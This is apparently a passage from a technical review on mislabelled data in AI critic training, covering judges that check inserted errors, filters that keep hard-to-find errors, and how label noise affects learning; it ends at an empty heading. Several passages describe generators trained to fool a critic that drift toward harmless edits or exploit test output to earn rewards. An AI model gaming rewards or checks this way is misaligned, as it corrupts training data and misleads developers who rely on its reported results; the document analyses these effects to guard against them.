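Xi and colleagues used model judges for errors of this harder kind, after inserting one error against each key claim in 623 machine learning papers. The table shows how many errors were left after each filter:

| Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors inserted | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| A judge considers the error valid | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| A judge considers it hard enough | 3,373 | 1,722 |
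| The passage to be changed exists in the paper | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| The inserting model fails to find the error | 1,560 | 632 |
| The edited paper compiles | 1,287 | 468 |

They then kept one error per paper, which left 448 by Gemini and 265 by GPT-5.

The validity judge was a fresh instance of the model that had inserted the error. It received the claim, both versions of the passage, the explanation of the error and the whole paper. It had to confirm that the new text introduced a real error, did not announce it, and did not merely point out an existing weakness. It rejected 17 of Gemini's errors and 49 of GPT-5's, or 0.5% overall.

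Human reviewers checked one error by each model in the same 59 papers. They were stricter, accepting 90% of Gemini's errors and 97% of GPT-5's. The 95% intervals are wide (about 80% to 95% for Gemini and 88% to 99% for GPT-5) and overlap, so this audit doesn't show that GPT-5 is more reliable.

Some of the invalid edits only highlighted an existing limitation. The judge already had explicit instructions to reject such edits, so clearer instructions might not have helped.

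The judge's rejection rate and the audit results aren't directly comparable, because the other filters removed many real errors that were easy to find. But the judge can't have removed many invalid errors. If 5% of the original insertions were invalid, a judge that rejected 0.5% of all the insertions caught at most a tenth of the invalid ones.

A closer check of 29 of the 59 papers found a lower share of invalid errors. Two annotators read each paper, and they accepted all 29 of Gemini's errors and 28 of GPT-5's. If six of Gemini's 59 errors were invalid, a random selection of 29 would miss all six only about 1.3% of the time, so the two checks may have applied different standards. The estimated share of invalid errors is 1.7% (1 of 58) from the closer check and 6.8% (8 of 118) from the other.

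### Finding the other passages an error affects

One example that passed every filter comes from a paper about reviewers who collude to review each other's work. Reviewers bid for the papers they want, and a formula turns each bid and the similarity between the paper and the reviewer's own work into a score. In the original, a bid doubles the score, but Gemini changed the formula so that a bid adds 0.1. For a typical similarity of 0.52, a bid now raises the score from 0.26 to 0.36 instead of to 0.52.

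According to Gemini's explanation, bids are now too weak for the colluders to obtain up to 30% of their target papers, the share claimed in the paper. This is plausible, but only rerunning the experiment could confirm it. A critic trained on this record could learn to present such guesses as fact.

Xi and colleagues used another instance of the model, given the same information as the judge, to find other passages that the edit had made wrong. In this case it found five, all reporting the colluders' success. A model under test got credit for quoting the edited passage or any of these five.

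This is fairer to a critic that identifies a consequence of the error before its cause. But a critic that questions the 30% figure for an unrelated reason gets the same credit as one that identifies the formula. A program compared the quotations word by word, and a model judge provided a second assessment. People disagreed with 6 of the 68 answers that this system counted as successes. If a developer used the same system to reward a critic, about one reward in eleven would be undeserved. Also comparing the critic's explanation with the recorded one should prevent some of these undeserved rewards.

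### Acceptance is not accuracy

Several other datasets use similar checks. *PRMBench* (Song and colleagues) relied on format rules and volunteers. *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) inserted 20 types of error into mathematical solutions and used a model judge from a different company. *MPBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did something similar for questions that include images. *CECOR* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) altered factual claims to train models that correct them.

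| Dataset | Inserting model | Checks | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | GPT-4o | Format rules; five volunteers read a tenth of the items | Over 92% correct and reasonable |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | Format rules; Gemini 2.5 Pro judges each item; three volunteers recheck a tenth | Judge accepts 92.7%; 93.3% agreement with people |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Format rules; GPT-4 review; difficulty filter; three annotators read 300 items | Agreement above 95% |
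| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Five filters, including contradiction with the evidence | Better corrections than without the filters |

These percentages measure different things. Song and colleagues asked the volunteers whether each altered solution was believable, really wrong and wrong in the intended way. The volunteers gave one answer covering all three, so some of the 8% they rejected may contain genuine errors of the wrong type. If the unread items are like the sample, up to about 500 of the 6,216 would fail the same test.

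The 92.7% from Li and colleagues is only the share of items that the judge accepted. If 92.7% of the items were valid and the judge made no mistakes, it would accept 92.7%, and all the accepted items would be valid. If only 80% were valid and the judge accepted items at random 92.7% of the time, the acceptance rate would be the same, but only 80% of the accepted items would be valid.

Agreement with people is better evidence, but it can also mislead when nearly every answer is "yes". If people and the judge each accepted 92.7% of the items at random, they would still agree on 86.5%. Agreement of 93.3% therefore gives a kappa of about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. This assumes that the volunteers saw items from before the filter. If they saw only accepted items, they rejected 6.7% of them, a rate equivalent to about 200 of the 2,995 items in the final dataset.

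Xu and colleagues asked annotators whether the inserted errors were valid, but reported only an "agreement rate". If this rate measures how often the annotators agreed with one another, it doesn't show how many errors were valid, because they could also have agreed that an error was invalid.

Zhu and colleagues' check is easier to interpret because each claim comes with evidence. They break a true claim into simple reasoning steps, corrupt one step and turn the result back into a sentence. For example, "the person with the wider scope of profession" becomes "the person with the narrower scope". They keep the new claim only if it has a suitable length, differs from the original, reads fluently, still needs at least two reasoning steps and contradicts the evidence. Requiring a contradiction should remove replacements that happen to be true, as well as claims that the evidence neither supports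 nor refutes.

On a test of claims that require several pieces of evidence, filtering raised the score of a corrector with 1 billion parameters from 0.25 to 0.34 with supervised training alone, and from 0.48 to 0.62 with reinforcement learning added. GPT-4o mini gave these scores, but it had also generated the training data and supplied the rewards. The comparison also removed all five filters at once, so the contradiction check may account for only part of the gain.

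### Sorting errors into unreal, minor and substantial

A yes-or-no judge can't distinguish an error that doesn't exist from one that doesn't matter. In October 2026, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, described a validator that separates them. One model searches a mathematical solution for possible errors, first as a whole and then in smaller parts. The validator then receives the problem, the full solution and one proposed error, and gives one of three verdicts:

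- **Not real:** The objection misreads the solution, ignores a condition or is mathematically wrong.
- **Minor:** The error exists but is no reason to reject the solution.
- **Substantial:** The error is a good reason to reject the solution.

The validator first restates the exact claim that the objection disputes. If the objection uses a counterexample, the validator checks that it meets all of the claim's conditions. The validator must also distinguish a missing explanation from a false conclusion. It judges severity last, using a standard chosen for the dataset. For olympiad solutions, a missing argument that isn't routine counts as substantial. For research problems, where experts accept proof sketches, the same gap can be minor.

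Nie and colleagues trained the validator, based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, as follows:

1. They collected solutions already known to be valid or invalid, and had a model propose errors in each.
2. For a valid solution, they labelled every proposed error as not substantial.
3. For an invalid solution, the untrained validator judged each proposed error five times with the reference answer in view. They kept the error as a substantial one if at least three verdicts agreed, and discarded it otherwise.
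4. They removed easy examples, on which the untrained validator was right all five times without the reference answer. This left 903 errors labelled not substantial and 784 labelled substantial.
5. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a verdict that matched the label and 0 otherwise. For errors labelled not substantial, both "not real" and "minor" counted as right.

The validator therefore learns to reach without a reference answer the verdicts that it could reach with one. The table shows the share of invalid solutions that the system rejected when it could wrongly reject at most 5% of valid ones:

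| Test | No training | Trained without step 3's check | Trained with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 70.4% | 84.8% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 84.7% | 82.6% | 83.2% |
| Research problems | 58.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |

The middle column shows results from a version that assumed the errors proposed for invalid solutions were substantial, without checking each one. Checking them improved results on all three tests, though the gain on Hard2Verify was within the variation between repeated trials.

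A developer could check injected errors with this kind of validator by giving it each error record as the proposed error. A verdict of "not real" would identify corruptions that had no effect and explanations that are wrong, while "minor" would identify changes that the specification tolerates. But the validator assesses only the error it receives, so it wouldn't find unrecorded errors elsewhere.

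Nie and colleagues' instructions to their validator are also better suited to checking injected errors than the instructions to the judge in *FLAWS*. Xi and colleagues told their judge that the modified text introduced an error and that its job was "very simple". Nie and colleagues present the proposed error as a hypothesis and tell the validator that wrongly rejecting a solution is worse than missing an error. This scepticism suits injected errors because discarding a real one does little harm.

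### How much a filter improves the data

The quality of filtered data depends on three numbers: the share of insertions that are valid (v), the share of valid ones that the judge accepts (a), and the share of invalid ones that it accepts (b). The share of kept insertions that are valid is then:

valid share = v × a ÷ (v × a + (1 − v) × b)

Suppose a model inserts 1,000 errors, of which 800 are valid, and a judge accepts 95% of the valid ones and 30% of the invalid ones. It keeps 760 valid errors and 60 invalid ones, so 92.7% of the kept errors are valid. A second judge with the same acceptance rates can improve on this, but how much depends on whether it makes the same mistakes:

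| Filtering | Valid errors kept | Invalid errors kept | Valid share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 80.0% |
| One judge | 760 | 60 | 92.7% |
| Two judges with independent mistakes | 722 | 18 | 97.6% |
| Two judges that partly share mistakes | 722 | 39 | 94.9% |
| Two judges that always agree | 760 | 60 | 92.7% |

In the fourth row, the second judge makes the same mistake as the first on 30 of the 60 invalid errors, accepting all 30. It judges the other 30 independently and accepts 9.

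The judge's ability to reject invalid errors matters most. Halving b, the share of invalid errors it accepts, from 30% to 15% increases the valid share after one judge from 92.7% to 96.2%. Raising a, the share of valid errors it accepts, from 95% to 100% increases the valid share only to 93.0%. The valid share also depends on the inserting model. If only half of that model's errors are valid, a judge with the original a and b leaves a valid share of 76%.

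Retrying can undo much of the benefit of using a judge. Suppose a model can't find a real error to insert in a particular text but gets five attempts. If the judge has a 30% chance of accepting each invalid attempt, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 83%. Many of the false labels will then come from texts in which real errors are hard to insert.

Asking the same judge more times has limited value. When Nie and colleagues had a model judge whole solutions and increased the number of votes from 16 to 64, the share of invalid Putnam solutions it rejected went from 41.4% to 39.7%, with wrong rejections limited to 5%. On research problems the share stayed at 35.6%. Extra votes average out random variation but can't correct an error the model makes every time. They can still help when the limit is very strict. When no wrong rejections were allowed, increasing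 the validator's votes from 10 to 30 raised its rejection rate on research problems from 38.7% to 56.5%.

### Judges that share the inserting model's mistakes

A judge from the same family as the inserting model is especially likely to repeat its mistakes. If a model wrongly treats a condition as necessary for a theorem, it may remove that condition to insert an "error". A fresh instance will probably make the same mistake and confirm the edit as an error. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used one Claude model to audit another's proofs, so their audit has the same weakness.

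*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows how wrong a model's approval of its own work can be. The pipeline gives a model a correct proof, the official marking scheme and a target grade from 0 to 7, and has it insert errors that should lower the proof's grade to the target. The same model then criticises and revises the proof until it has approved the result several times in a row.

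Two experts graded a sample based on 50 problems. The recorded grade matched theirs exactly in 67% of cases, was within one point in 83%, and was off by at least two points in the other 17%. The two experts never differed from each other by more than one point. A grade can be wrong even when every inserted error is real, so the 17% isn't a rate of false errors. But repeated approval by the same model did not guarantee an accurate record.

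Using a judge from another company, as Li and colleagues did, should reduce shared mistakes but can't remove them, because different models learn from much of the same text. Xi and colleagues could have had GPT-5 and Gemini judge each other's errors, which would have shown how often the two disagree.

Human reviewers are also useful where the judges disagree. In the example with independent judges, the second judge rejects 80 of the 820 errors that the first accepted. Of those 80, 42 are invalid and 38 are valid, so people who read all 80 could recover the 38 valid ones.

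### Showing the judge the explanation

A judge that sees the claimed explanation has an easier task, because it can check one objection instead of searching the whole text. Nie and colleagues tested the same model on both tasks, using research problems. The model scored 0.68 at judging whole solutions and 0.90 at judging proposed errors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gap is only suggestive, because experts labelled the solutions while another model labelled the proposed errors.

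The judge also has to see the explanation to check it, but a fluent explanation could lead the judge to accept an error that isn't there. Yeadon and colleagues saw a related effect. When they gave models the correct answers, the models more often flagged a step after the first error.

A developer can reduce this risk by having the model judge each case twice. The judge first receives the original and corrupted versions, unlabelled and in random order, and reports whether either contains an error and why. It then receives the error record and compares it with its first answer. If the judge identifies the same fault both times, the record's explanation can't have suggested it. If the judge misses the fault in the first round, the record may still be correct, because the error may be subtle. Discarding every such case would leave mostly easy errors.

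The developer can use decoys to measure how easily explanations mislead a judge. The developer rewords some passages without changing their meaning, writes a convincing explanation of a supposed error in each, and mixes these decoys with the real insertions. The share of decoys that the judge accepts estimates b. This estimate may be too low, because a deliberate rewording can be easier to recognise as harmless than a harmless change that a model wrongly labelled as an error.

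### How many records people need to check

Checking a random sample of the final dataset gives an estimate of residual noise, the share of records still wrong after all filtering. The sample must come after the last filter, because each filter can change the share of false labels.

If people find no wrong records in a sample of n, they can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 3 ÷ n. A perfect result on 59 records therefore limits residual noise to 5%. Every wrong record they find increases the sample they need:

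| Wrong records found | Sample needed for a 5% limit | Sample needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The size of the dataset hardly matters, so 299 records are enough whether it has ten thousand examples or a million. But the limit on the error rate applies only to the dataset as a whole. A tenth of Li and colleagues' items is about 300, an average of 15 for each of the 20 error types. Even if all 15 records for one type were right, up to 18% of the records of that type could be wrong. A developer who suspects that one type is unreliable needs a separate sample for it.

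People can also help decide how strict a judge should be. Nie and colleagues set the threshold so that their system rejected at most one of 100 valid solutions. This gave 90% confidence that the system would reject no more than 5% of similar valid solutions. On new Putnam problems, it rejected 2 of 50 valid solutions and 45 of 58 invalid ones.

For injected errors, it is more useful to limit how many invalid ones the judge accepts, and setting that limit requires a collection of invalid examples. If 7% of insertions are invalid, people have to read about 1,400 to find 100. Using decoys for the initial setting takes less work, and people can then test that setting on a smaller number of natural cases.

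These calculations assume that the human reviewers judge every record correctly. If they notice only 80% of the wrong records, a measured rate of 4% means a true rate of 5%, before allowing for the size of the sample. Having two people judge each record independently reveals some of their mistakes, but not the mistakes they both make.

Expert labels can be wrong even on well-studied material. Nie and colleagues re-examined Hard2Verify, in which experts had labelled every step of 200 solutions, and relabelled five of the 42 "valid" solutions as invalid. One of the five contained the false claim that if a rectangle is divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, every cut must run all the way across. A wide rectangle above two narrow ones is a counterexample, because the cut between the narrow ones stops at the wide one.

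## Why keeping only hard-to-find errors concentrates false labels

A critic learns little from errors it already finds. Developers therefore often run a detector, either the critic itself or another model, on the injected errors and discard the ones it catches. This leaves harder examples, but it also leaves the corruptions that failed to introduce an error, since the detector has nothing to catch in them.

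### How the share grows

Suppose a model makes 1,000 edits, of which 980 are real errors and 20 are harmless. A detector finds 90% of the real errors, and the developer discards those 882. That leaves 98 real errors and all 20 harmless edits, so the share of false error labels rises from 2% to 17%.

In general, if h is the share of harmless edits at the start and d is the share of real errors that the detector finds:

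harmless share among survivors = h ÷ (h + (1 − h) × (1 − d))

| Real errors found (d) | Starting from 2% harmless | Starting from 5% harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.9% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 9.3% | 20.8% |
| 90% | 16.9% | 34.5% |
| 95% | 29.0% | 51.3% |
| 99% | 67.1% | 84.0% |

A better critic makes the problem worse. If a developer filters with the critic again each time it improves, the share of false labels in the kept data rises each round, even though the model inserting the errors hasn't changed.

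The formula holds only if the detector never flags a harmless edit, but in practice detectors raise false alarms. If the detector flags half of the 20 harmless edits, the other 10 make up 9.3% of the edits that are kept. If it flags 90% of them, the same rate as for real errors, their share stays at 2%. The filter therefore concentrates false labels whenever the detector flags real errors at a higher rate than harmless edits, as any useful detector does.

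CriticGPT's contractors needed the critic to miss a bug at least once in three tries, which is a mild filter. If the critic found each real bug half of the time, 87.5% of the real bugs would pass. If 2% of the inserted bugs were harmless before filtering, that share would rise only to 2.3%.

### What the formula implies for FLAWS

*FLAWS*, the collection of errors in machine learning papers, used a filter of this kind. Xi and colleagues had GPT-5 search the edited papers for the errors it had inserted, which cut the number of errors from 1,358 to 632. Human reviewers later rejected only 2 of 59 errors (3.4%).

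If GPT-5 never flagged a harmless edit, the roughly 21 harmless edits among the 632 survivors were the only ones in the 1,358, so the starting rate was 1.6% and GPT-5 found 54% of the real errors. If it flagged harmless edits as often as real errors, the starting rate was 3.4%. The sample is small, so even under the first assumption the starting rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 5%. The low rate in the audit is consistent with the formula, because a filter that finds about half of the real errors can only roughly double a small share of harmless edits.

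An earlier filter probably had a larger effect. GPT-5 had judged 81% of its own errors too easy, compared with 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If we again assume that neither filter removed any harmless edits, the audit results imply that 4.5% of Gemini's original edits were harmless, and 0.3% of GPT-5's. If GPT-5 had started at Gemini's rate, about half of its surviving edits would have been harmless.

GPT-5 may be that much better at inserting errors, but the filters probably removed some harmless edits too. The model that rated difficulty was given an explanation of each error, so it could reject a harmless edit because the supposed error sounded obvious. In the search, quoting an affected passage counted as finding the error. GPT-5 typically quoted nine passages per paper when Xi and colleagues tested it on the finished benchmark, so it could sometimes hit a harmless edit by chance.

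### The same effect in self-written questions

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, measured the effect more directly in R-Zero, a system in which one model writes mathematics questions and another learns by solving them. R-Zero keeps questions on which 30% to 80% of the solver's answers agree, since these should be neither too easy nor too hard. But a missing condition or a contradiction in a question can also make the solver's answers disagree, so the question looks hard.

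By the fifth round, only 39.5% of a sample of the questions were valid, according to GPT-5.6-Sol. Among those that passed the filter, 27.6% were valid. Invalid questions were therefore about 1.7 times as likely to pass as valid ones.

The filter explains only part of the problem, because 76.5% of the unfiltered questions had been valid in the first round. R-Zero also trains the question writer, giving the highest reward to questions on which half of the solver's answers agree. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar decline in VisPlay, which trains models to answer questions about images. The estimated accuracy of VisPlay's answer labels fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds as its question writer got stronger.

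### Generators paid to go undetected

The same problem arises when a model is trained to insert errors. Suppose this generator gets a reward of 1 when the critic misses its edit and 0 when the critic flags it. If the critic flags 70% of real errors and 10% of harmless edits, the average reward is 0.3 for a real error and 0.9 for a harmless edit. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the generator towards harmless edits, and the difference in reward grows as the critic improves.

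BugLab, an early system, had this weakness. In *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021) trained a selector to choose small code changes that a detector would find hard to locate and repair. BugLab did not check whether a change affected the program's behaviour. The trained detector sometimes suggested pointless repairs, such as replacing `x.find(y) <= -1` with `x.find(y) == -1`, which is equivalent because Python's `find` never returns less than −1. The researchers attributed these suggestions to the selector, which had treated such changes as bugs. They inspected 1,000 of the detector's warnings about popular Python packages and found only 19 real bugs.

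Chen and colleagues trained their generator with and without a penalty for harmless edits. With the penalty, the share of its corrupted steps that passed the strict answer check rose from 21.5% to 33.6% over two rounds. In the version without it, they trained the generator only on steps that had passed and rewarded those that fooled the critic, so harmless edits were neither rewarded nor penalised. The share fell to 12.1% after one round.

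### Adversarial training with a separate check

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, set up a similar game with an explicit penalty. A generator rewrites one step of a correct solution from the MATH dataset, and a process reward model judges whether the new step is correct. Both start from Llama-3.1-8B. An automatic check decides whether the step is really wrong, which determines the rewards:

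| New step | Critic's verdict | Generator's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

If the check is reliable, a harmless edit always earns less than a real error, even one that the critic catches.

The check compares the new step with the original. The new step must be between half and twice as long, and similar in wording and meaning without being identical. The check then looks for evidence of an error:

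- The two steps give different results when simplified as formulas or evaluated with test numbers.
- The new step uses an illegal operation, such as division by zero.
- It applies a theorem whose conditions don't hold.
- Its units are inconsistent, or a variable changes its role.

Some of these tests work only if the program can extract a formula from the text, and the paper doesn't make clear how the tests combine when one can't be applied. An edit can also change the result without introducing an error. For a 3 by 4 rectangle, replacing "the area is 12" with "the perimeter is 14" changes the number, but both statements are true.

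The penalty would still work if the check made occasional mistakes. If the check wrongly accepts a share e of harmless edits and the critic flags none of them, these edits earn 2e − 1 on average. When real errors earn 0.3, harmless edits earn more only if e exceeds 65%. But a generator can learn to produce a kind of harmless edit that the check always accepts, each earning +1. A low average error rate on ordinary edits therefore doesn't guarantee correctly labelled data from a trained generator.

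The errors did become subtler in one problem about a die with faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. After the first roll, either the odd or the even numbers change, depending on the result, and the task is to find the chance that the second roll is a 2. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later, it correctly found chances of 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but took their plain average, 1/4. An even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the right answer is 2/9.

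The researchers used the trained critic to guide four larger models on five mathematics benchmarks. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best competing critic, but the individual scores in their results average only about 2.3 points higher. The new critic was no better on problems from MATH, its training source, so the gains came from other benchmarks. It still missed cases in which a solver used a theorem without checking its conditions. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator rarely produced such errors. The experiments compare whole training methods, so they don't show how many of the generator's errors were real.

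### Paying for bugs that can be repaired

Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, reward a generator for bugs of medium difficulty. One model with 7 billion parameters learns both to insert bugs into Python functions and to repair them. A bug is valid if the program runs and fails at least one test. The model then tries to repair each valid bug four times, and the generator's basic reward is:

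- −1 if the bug is invalid.
- +1 if between 25% and 75% of the repairs succeed.
- −0.2 if all or none of them succeed.

With this measure, a harmless edit looks easy to repair, because the program already passes the tests and a "repair" that returns it unchanged succeeds every time. Even without the separate validity rule, the edit would earn −0.2, whereas a reward for going undetected would give it the highest score.

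The reward still depends on the tests. If an edit breaks only an overly strict test, the model can learn from the test output how to pass it, and the false bug may receive a reward of +1. A test that fails at random can also produce a medium repair rate. The Self-Play SWE-RL paper anticipated this trick.

Valid bugs of medium difficulty can also be unrealistic. As training continued, the model got better at repairing its own bugs but worse at repairing those made by people. Choi and colleagues therefore collected 900 reference bugs from people and other models. They gave the generator a small bonus for edits that resembled the reference bugs, and mixed those bugs into the repair practice. The model then repaired 36.1% of new bugs from the same sources, compared with 29.1% after ordinary self-play and 25.8% before training. It repaired 30.9% with the bonus alone and 29.5% with the mixing alone.

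### Selecting hard errors safely

Despite these risks, the difficulty of the errors matters. If GPT-5 judged the difficulty of its insertions in *FLAWS* roughly correctly, a critic trained on all of them would spend about four-fifths of its practice on easy errors. When Chen and colleagues produced new training data with a generator that fooled the current critic only 13.2% of the time, the critic's accuracy on *ProcessBench* fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. Accuracy rose to 77.7% when they instead used an earlier critic, which the generator fooled 32.5% of the time, to produce the data.

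With one of BugLab's two model designs, the detector located and repaired 24.2% of 2,374 real bugs when trained on selected changes, compared with 21.2% when trained on random ones. But when Allamanis and colleagues tested both versions on the same programs after developers had fixed the bugs, the version trained on selected changes accepted only 32.9% as correct, compared with 47.5% for the other. Harmless edits labelled as bugs could have caused this, although training on harder bugs may also have made the detector more likely to report bugs. Its confidence scores still separated real bugs from false alarms better than the other version's, so a stricter threshold for reporting bugs could prevent some of the additional false alarms.

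A trained generator needs a validity check before it is rewarded for difficulty. Li and colleagues added one to their question-writing system by teaching the solver to answer "invalid". A question earns a difficulty reward only if no more than half of the solver's nine answers are "invalid". With this rule and a check for repeated questions, the solver finished ten rounds 5.75 points above its starting score on mathematics, whereas R-Zero finished 11.57 points below.

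Even a good validity check accepts some harmless edits, and selecting for hard-to-find errors then increases their share of the examples. A second check after selection is therefore worthwhile, and it takes less work because fewer examples remain. In the example at the start of this section, it would cover 118 edits instead of 1,000. If it accepts 95% of real errors and 30% of harmless edits, it keeps about 93 real errors and 6 harmless edits, which reduces the false share from 17% to 6%. It should use a different method or model from the earlier check, because the earlier check already accepted the remaining harmless edits.

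Another safeguard is to keep only errors that the critic finds in some attempts but not all. Suppose the critic gets four attempts at each edit, and an attempt counts only if its objection matches the reason recorded for that edit. A real error that the critic finds 30% of the time then has a 75% chance of being kept, compared with 19% for a harmless edit that draws a matching false alarm 5% of the time. This rule discards errors that the critic never finds, which may be the ones it most needs to practise on. To confirm those errors, a developer needs evidence from outside the critic, such as an exposing test, a formal proof that the altered claim is false, or an expert's judgement.

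## How much mislabelling critic training tolerates

Some wrong records get through every check, and stricter checks discard more good examples, so developers have to decide how much noise to accept. This decision depends on how many records are wrong, whether they follow a pattern, and what the critic has to produce.

### Random flips weaken the signal

The simplest case is a critic that gives only a verdict. Let a be the share of truly faulty programs that the dataset records as clean, and b the share of truly sound programs that it records as faulty. Assume for now that these flips are random, so no kind of program is more likely than another to have a wrong label. If a program's code gives it a probability q of being faulty, the probability that its label is "faulty" is:

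P(labelled faulty) = (1 − a) × q + b × (1 − q) = b + (1 − a − b) × q

A critic trained on many such labels learns this probability instead of q. As long as a + b is below 1, this probability rises with q, so the critic still ranks programs correctly by how likely they are to be faulty. But the differences in probability between programs are multiplied by 1 − a − b, which makes them smaller and harder to learn from a limited number of examples.

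Suppose a dataset has 1,000 corrupted programs, of which 10% are ineffective corruptions, and 1,000 supposedly clean ones, of which 5% contain an unrecorded error:

| | Labelled faulty | Labelled clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly faulty | 900 | 50 | 950 |
| Truly sound | 100 | 950 | 1,050 |

Here a is 50 ÷ 950, or 5.3%, and b is 100 ÷ 1,050, or 9.5%, so the factor is 0.85. To make up for the weaker signal, the developer needs roughly 1 ÷ 0.85² times as many examples, or 38% more.

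The flips also move the critic's threshold. If it flags a program when the learned probability exceeds 50%, the true probability at that point is:

q = (0.5 − b) ÷ (1 − a − b)

In the example, the threshold is 47.5%, so the critic flags programs slightly too readily. If half of the corruptions were ineffective, as with the edits Foster and colleagues inspected at Meta, the factor would fall to 0.56 and the threshold to 27.5%. The critic would then flag many programs that are probably sound. Random label flips don't change how the critic ranks programs, so the developer can correct this by choosing a new threshold on a small set of carefully checked programs.

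The factor reaches zero when corrupted programs are no more likely to be faulty than the clean ones. In this example, this happens when 95% of the corruptions are ineffective. Few pipelines start near that level, but repeatedly discarding the errors that a strong critic finds can raise the share towards it.

### Why real noise does more damage

Real labelling mistakes tend to cluster. Suppose all 100 ineffective corruptions replace `>` with `>=` where ties make no difference. Overall, b is still 9.5%, but for sound programs with this edit it is 100%. If the critic can recognise the edit, it learns to report it as a bug. More examples from the same pipeline make it more confident, and changing the threshold doesn't help because the critic ranks these programs wrongly.

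Labelling mistakes can also cluster by difficulty. Xie and colleagues tried to correct mistakes in sampled labels. These mistakes depend on the problem and the model, so they recur in similar places.

The formula also covers only the verdict, whereas many critics learn from locations and explanations too. *Critique to Verify* (2025) describes a critic trained on model-generated critiques, which were kept only if their final verdict was correct. In samples of 30, people judged 77% to 80% of these critiques to be sound, and a model judge accepted 80% to 83%. The true shares are uncertain because the samples are so small, but a correct verdict clearly doesn't guarantee a correct explanation.

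These mistakes add up. If 95% of the records in a dataset have the right verdict, 90% of those also have the right location, and 80% of those also have the right explanation, only 68% of the records are completely correct, but a developer who checks only the verdicts would report 5% noise.

Labelling errors in a test set limit how accurately a developer can measure a critic's performance. On the 2,000 programs in the example, a perfect critic would agree with the labels only 92.5% of the time, while a critic that had learned every labelling mistake would score 100%. A developer who used the same pipeline for training and testing could choose the worse critic. Test sets are usually much smaller than training sets, so checking them more strictly takes relatively little work.

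### Invented faults and punished findings

False error labels reward a critic for inventing faults, and unrecorded errors punish it for true findings. In the example, ineffective corruptions alone would lower the threshold to 45%, unrecorded errors alone would raise it to 52.5%, and both together give 47.5%. Although their effects on the threshold partly cancel out, the critic can still learn both to object to certain harmless edits and to ignore the kinds of bug that are common in the source programs.

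Even a small rise in the false-alarm rate matters when most work is sound. Suppose a critic reviews 1,000 programs, of which 20 are faulty, and finds 16 of them. If it wrongly flags 2% of the sound programs, 44% of its warnings are justified. If it flags 5% of them, only 25% are. The number of false alarms more than doubles, but accuracy falls by only about three percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could miss the problem.

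The two harms also need different precautions during training. Requiring a counterexample, as Bottman and Oblomkov did, guards against invented bugs, and checking unmatched findings before penalising them protects the correct ones.

### When the signal changes sign

The experiments that control the noise rate most directly train solvers, models that answer problems, rather than critics. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs with GRPO while randomly giving it wrong rewards. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts each problem several times and learns from how each attempt's reward compares with the group's average.

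For a solver, a is the share of right answers that earn no reward, and b is the share of wrong answers that earn one. Rad and colleagues use the same factor, J = 1 − a − b, and derive how fast the probability p of a wrong answer changes in a simplified model with one right and one wrong type of answer:

rate of change of p = −η × (J ÷ σ) × [p × (1 − p)]²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The other terms are positive, so wrong answers become rarer if J is positive and more common if J is negative.

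They trained the models for two passes over 10,239 problems, repeated each setting five times, and tested the models on 594 other problems. The original model solved about 12.8% of these test problems on the first attempt.

| Right answers denied a reward | Wrong answers rewarded | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
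| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The results match the predicted change at J = 0, where the model barely improved. At J = −0.1, it lost almost all of its ability to solve the problems. Training with error rates of 10% and 20% kept 5.8 of the 8.0 points gained with perfect rewards.

The paper's phrase "rate, not fate" means that if J is positive, noise only slows training, so more training should eventually lead to the same accuracy. The experiment doesn't confirm this, because the noisy runs were still behind when it ended. The argument also assumes that wrong rewards are independent. If a test always accepts the same wrong program, J can be negative for that problem even if it is positive on average, and more training would reinforce the wrong program.

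Even when J was the same, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than denying rewards to right ones. Rad and colleagues connect this with their result that errors eventually disappear faster when no right answer is denied a reward. But that result favours the setting where wrong answers were rewarded, which did worse. The equation explains the difference at the start of training, when about 87% of the answers were wrong. Rewarding 70% of wrong answers then makes σ much larger than denying rewards to 70% of right ones, and the equation predicts that learning starts about 2.3 times slower.

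A critic that supplies rewards for a solver rewards a wrong answer whenever it misses an error, so unrecorded errors in its training data may do more harm than false alarms. For a critic that advises programmers, false alarms may be the bigger problem.

### Changing errors and fixed errors

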